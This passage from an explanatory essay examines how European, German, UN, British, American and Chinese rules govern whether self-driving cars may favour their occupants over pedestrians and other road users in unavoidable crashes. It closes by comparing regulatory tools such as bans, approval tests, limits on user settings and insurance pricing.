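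Regulators could later learn some of this from crash reports. Makers must notify the authorities of serious crashes without delay, and Ciuffo and colleagues suggest that they include the number of occupants and other road users killed or seriously injured. If makers list the two groups separately, European regulators will have a breakdown that is missing from the American crash reports used for Waymo's figures.

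The regulation requires the vehicle to record events such as the start of an emergency manoeuvre, with the time, the place and, where appropriate, the reason. The list does not include the risks the software estimated for the occupants and for people outside the car. Without those estimates, an investigator may be unable to tell whether a car hit a pedestrian to protect its passenger or because it failed to detect her in time.

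### The German origins of the rule

The European ban closely resembles a German one that took effect shortly before it. Germany had set up an ethics commission in 2016 under Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. As Kirchmair recounts, Rule 9 of the commission's 2017 report prohibited distinctions by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibited offsetting victims, or justifying one person's death by the lives it saves. The commission added that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable, but that people "involved in the generation of mobility risks must not sacrifice non-involved parties."

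That last sentence comes close to a rule about occupants, because someone riding in a car helps to create a danger on the road and someone sitting outside a café does not. But it gives little protection to people in other cars, who also help to create the danger.

The commission's members could not agree on the reasoning behind Rule 9. They cited a 2006 judgment in which the Constitutional Court held that the state may not shoot down a hijacked aircraft to save people on the ground, because this would treat the innocent passengers as mere instruments. They also noted that cars differ because nobody knows in advance whom a car will hit, so if a program lowers everyone's risk equally, even its eventual victims had an interest in it. This is close to Gogoll and Müller's argument for a mandatory setting. The commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, but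 left open whether a car may hit the smaller number of people when everyone involved is already in danger.

Germany's 2021 Act on autonomous driving adopted the rules that caused little dispute. A driverless vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system that is designed to reduce harm, puts human life above property and animals, and gives no weight to personal characteristics when every option puts human life at risk. Kirchmair points out that the Act neither bans offsetting lives against one another nor requires a car to save the larger group.

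An ordinance of June 2022 then dealt with occupants. If a car can save its occupants from mortal danger only by endangering other people's lives, it may not put its occupants' protection ahead of theirs. Kirchmair calls this the "Mercedes rule" because it responded to Christoph von Hugo's remark about saving "the one in the car". The rule covers everyone in the surrounding traffic as well as uninvolved bystanders, so it protects more people than the commission's sentence did. The European regulation followed that August.

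Kirchmair mainly criticizes German law for still letting private companies decide whether a car should save the larger group. He thinks the state must decide, because Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights obliges governments to protect life. The state would bear responsibility whatever it chose. A law that made cars save the larger group would cause the deaths of the smaller one, and a law that forbade this would let more people die. Choosing at random would also lead to more deaths in total.

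Kirchmair argues that Article 2 neither requires nor forbids saving the greater number. One of his precedents is a 2011 judgment about the siege of a Moscow theatre, where Russian forces used a potentially lethal gas against hostage-takers. The European Court of Human Rights found that this did not violate the hostages' right to life, partly because they had a real chance of surviving. Kirchmair thinks the case of a self-driving car is similar, because the car compares chances of harm and is not designed to kill anyone. He concedes that the gas was meant to rescue the people it endangered. A pedestrian whom a car hits to save others gains nothing from it, so the precedent offers only limited support.

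German constitutional law might also prevent the state from going beyond equal treatment of occupants and people outside the car. Kirchmair quotes two lawyers, Stender-Vorwachs and Steege, who argue that a law making an occupant's life take "a back seat" to a pedestrian's would violate human dignity. If they are right, Germany could not compel makers to sell altruist cars, even though the European rule permits them. The objection is much weaker when an occupant travels alone and chooses an altruist setting himself.

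### The United Nations rules of 2026

In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two texts on automated driving. The first is a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale, including EU members and Japan, and it binds those that apply it. The second is a global technical regulation. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes it as a non-binding template for a wider group of countries that includes the United States and China.

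UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the new framework was expected to enter into force in about a month. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months from 30 July to object to the binding regulation, so the regulation cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. It will fail if more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

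The binding regulation will cover many more vehicles than the European one. It applies to cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). It also includes systems that drive by themselves on a motorway but hand control back to a driver elsewhere.

Published summaries of the two UN texts mention no rule on weighing occupants against outsiders. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes general duties from the draft, such as not causing collisions. When the vehicle cannot avoid one, it must "aim to mitigate its severity". The list of contents in NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) covers driving performance, interaction with users, safety management, testing and monitoring. The texts may still contain such a rule, because the European ban is only one sentence long and a summary could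 easily omit a sentence like it.

The duties in the UN texts would not settle the question by themselves. "Severity" could mean the force of the crash or the injuries it causes. A car hitting a pedestrian at 30 km/h crashes with much less force than one hitting a wall at 50 km/h, but the pedestrian may be hurt far worse than a belted occupant. The texts also require automated driving to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. That standard is a poor guide to dividing risk between occupants and people outside, because many legal systems excuse a driver who harms someone else to save himself.

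Inside Global Tech expects the EU to bring the UN regulation into its own approval system, under which countries recognise one another's approvals. If the UN text has no equivalent of the European ban, the Commission will need a way to keep the ban. Otherwise a manufacturer could get a car approved in Japan and sell it in Europe without any authority checking whether it favours its occupants.

### Britain, the United States and China

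Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to issue safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A British rule on weighing occupants against people outside the vehicle would most naturally belong in those principles, since a standard for overall safety does not determine how to divide the remaining risk between them. In *UN automated driving regulation*, Gardner (2026) expects the UN rules to help bring such vehicles to British roads.

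American makers certify their own vehicles, so no authority inspects the software before the cars are sold. Inside Global Tech reported in May 2026 that no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force, and Kirchmair found in 2023 that neither federal nor state law addressed crash dilemmas. He cites Arizona, where a 2021 law requires driverless operators to file a plan for dealing with the police and their cars to reach a safe state if the system fails. Unless a state has since passed a law on such dilemmas, an American maker may sell a car that favours its occupants, subject to product liability.

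That could change if Congress passes the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026 to replace differing state rules with a federal framework. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt the UN text as regulation, but that manufacturers may follow it voluntarily. European law could have a similar influence. Waymo plans to operate in Germany, where it would have to comply with the ban on occupant priority, and it may find it easier to test one weighting for every country than two.

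China issued ethics guidance on driving automation in 2025 and is preparing a national regulation. China's representative said in January 2026 that the regulation would build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions, according to UN meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). If the regulation included a clause on how a car weighs its occupants against people outside it, Chinese authorities would have a firmer basis for refusing to approve a car than the ethics guidance gives them.

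### Choosing a regulatory tool

A government can control the weighting in several ways besides a ban. They differ in who makes the final choice and in how anyone would discover a breach.

| Tool | Who decides the weighting | How a breach would come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on occupant priority | The maker, within a legal limit | Inspectors examine the software and test the car |
| Required disclosure | The maker | Tests contradict what the maker disclosed |
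| Approval tests | The regulator, through its scenarios and pass marks | The car fails a test |
| Limits on user settings | The occupant or owner, within a legal range | Inspectors check the menu and the car's records |
| Insurance pricing | The owner or fleet operator, who pays more for a selfish setting | The insurer compares the declared setting with the car's records |

A ban is easier to write than to enforce. Kirchmair argues that software needs more precise rules than people do, so legislators must "put numbers in the law." But if an inspector's risk estimates could be wrong by 20%, she could not prove that a car with a weighting of 1.1 had broken a strict limit of one. A legislature could keep equal weight as the rule and penalise makers only when tests show a weighting above, say, 1.25, much as police allow a margin for error when they measure speed.

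Public disclosure could make the problem worse, because buyers could see which cars favour their occupants. Confidential disclosure to a regulator avoids this, and the European system already gives inspectors access to confidential material. The regulator would still have to test the car, since equal weights in the code do not guarantee equal treatment on the road.

Approval tests can protect people outside the car without setting how they should be weighed against its occupants. Under the European regulation, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid any pedestrian in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If the pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle, the car must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. On the German risk curve, cutting the impact speed from 50 km/h to 30 km/h lowers an adult pedestrian's risk of death from about 8% to 1.5%. A maker cannot reduce the required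 protection to make occupants more comfortable and still pass.

Tests constrain a car's behaviour less in situations beyond their limits. If a pedestrian runs across at 8 km/h and the car can no longer avoid her, its maker may have it switch from avoiding the collision to reducing its severity. The maker must show that this increases the safety of "the vehicle occupants and the other road users", for example because braking is safer than another manoeuvre. That wording works well when braking protects everybody, but it gives little help when swerving would save the pedestrian and endanger the occupant. Fixed tests will also matter less under the UN regulation, which relies more on makers' safety management, written safety arguments and monitoring, as Japan's representative explained in the records at GlobalAutoRegs.

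Limits on user settings are the easiest to check, because an inspector can see whether the menu goes past 0.5. But the setting is only as reliable as the software's risk estimates, so the regulator would also have to test the car's behaviour at several settings, which costs more than testing one.

Insurance pricing leaves people free to choose their car's setting but would probably change few choices. Suppose a setting that favours the occupants adds a one-in-a-million chance each year that the car kills somebody outside, and such a death costs the insurer €5 million. The fair surcharge would be €5 a year. A company with 10,000 robotaxis would pay €50,000 a year, which is too little to make it reconsider how its cars weigh a passenger against a pedestrian.
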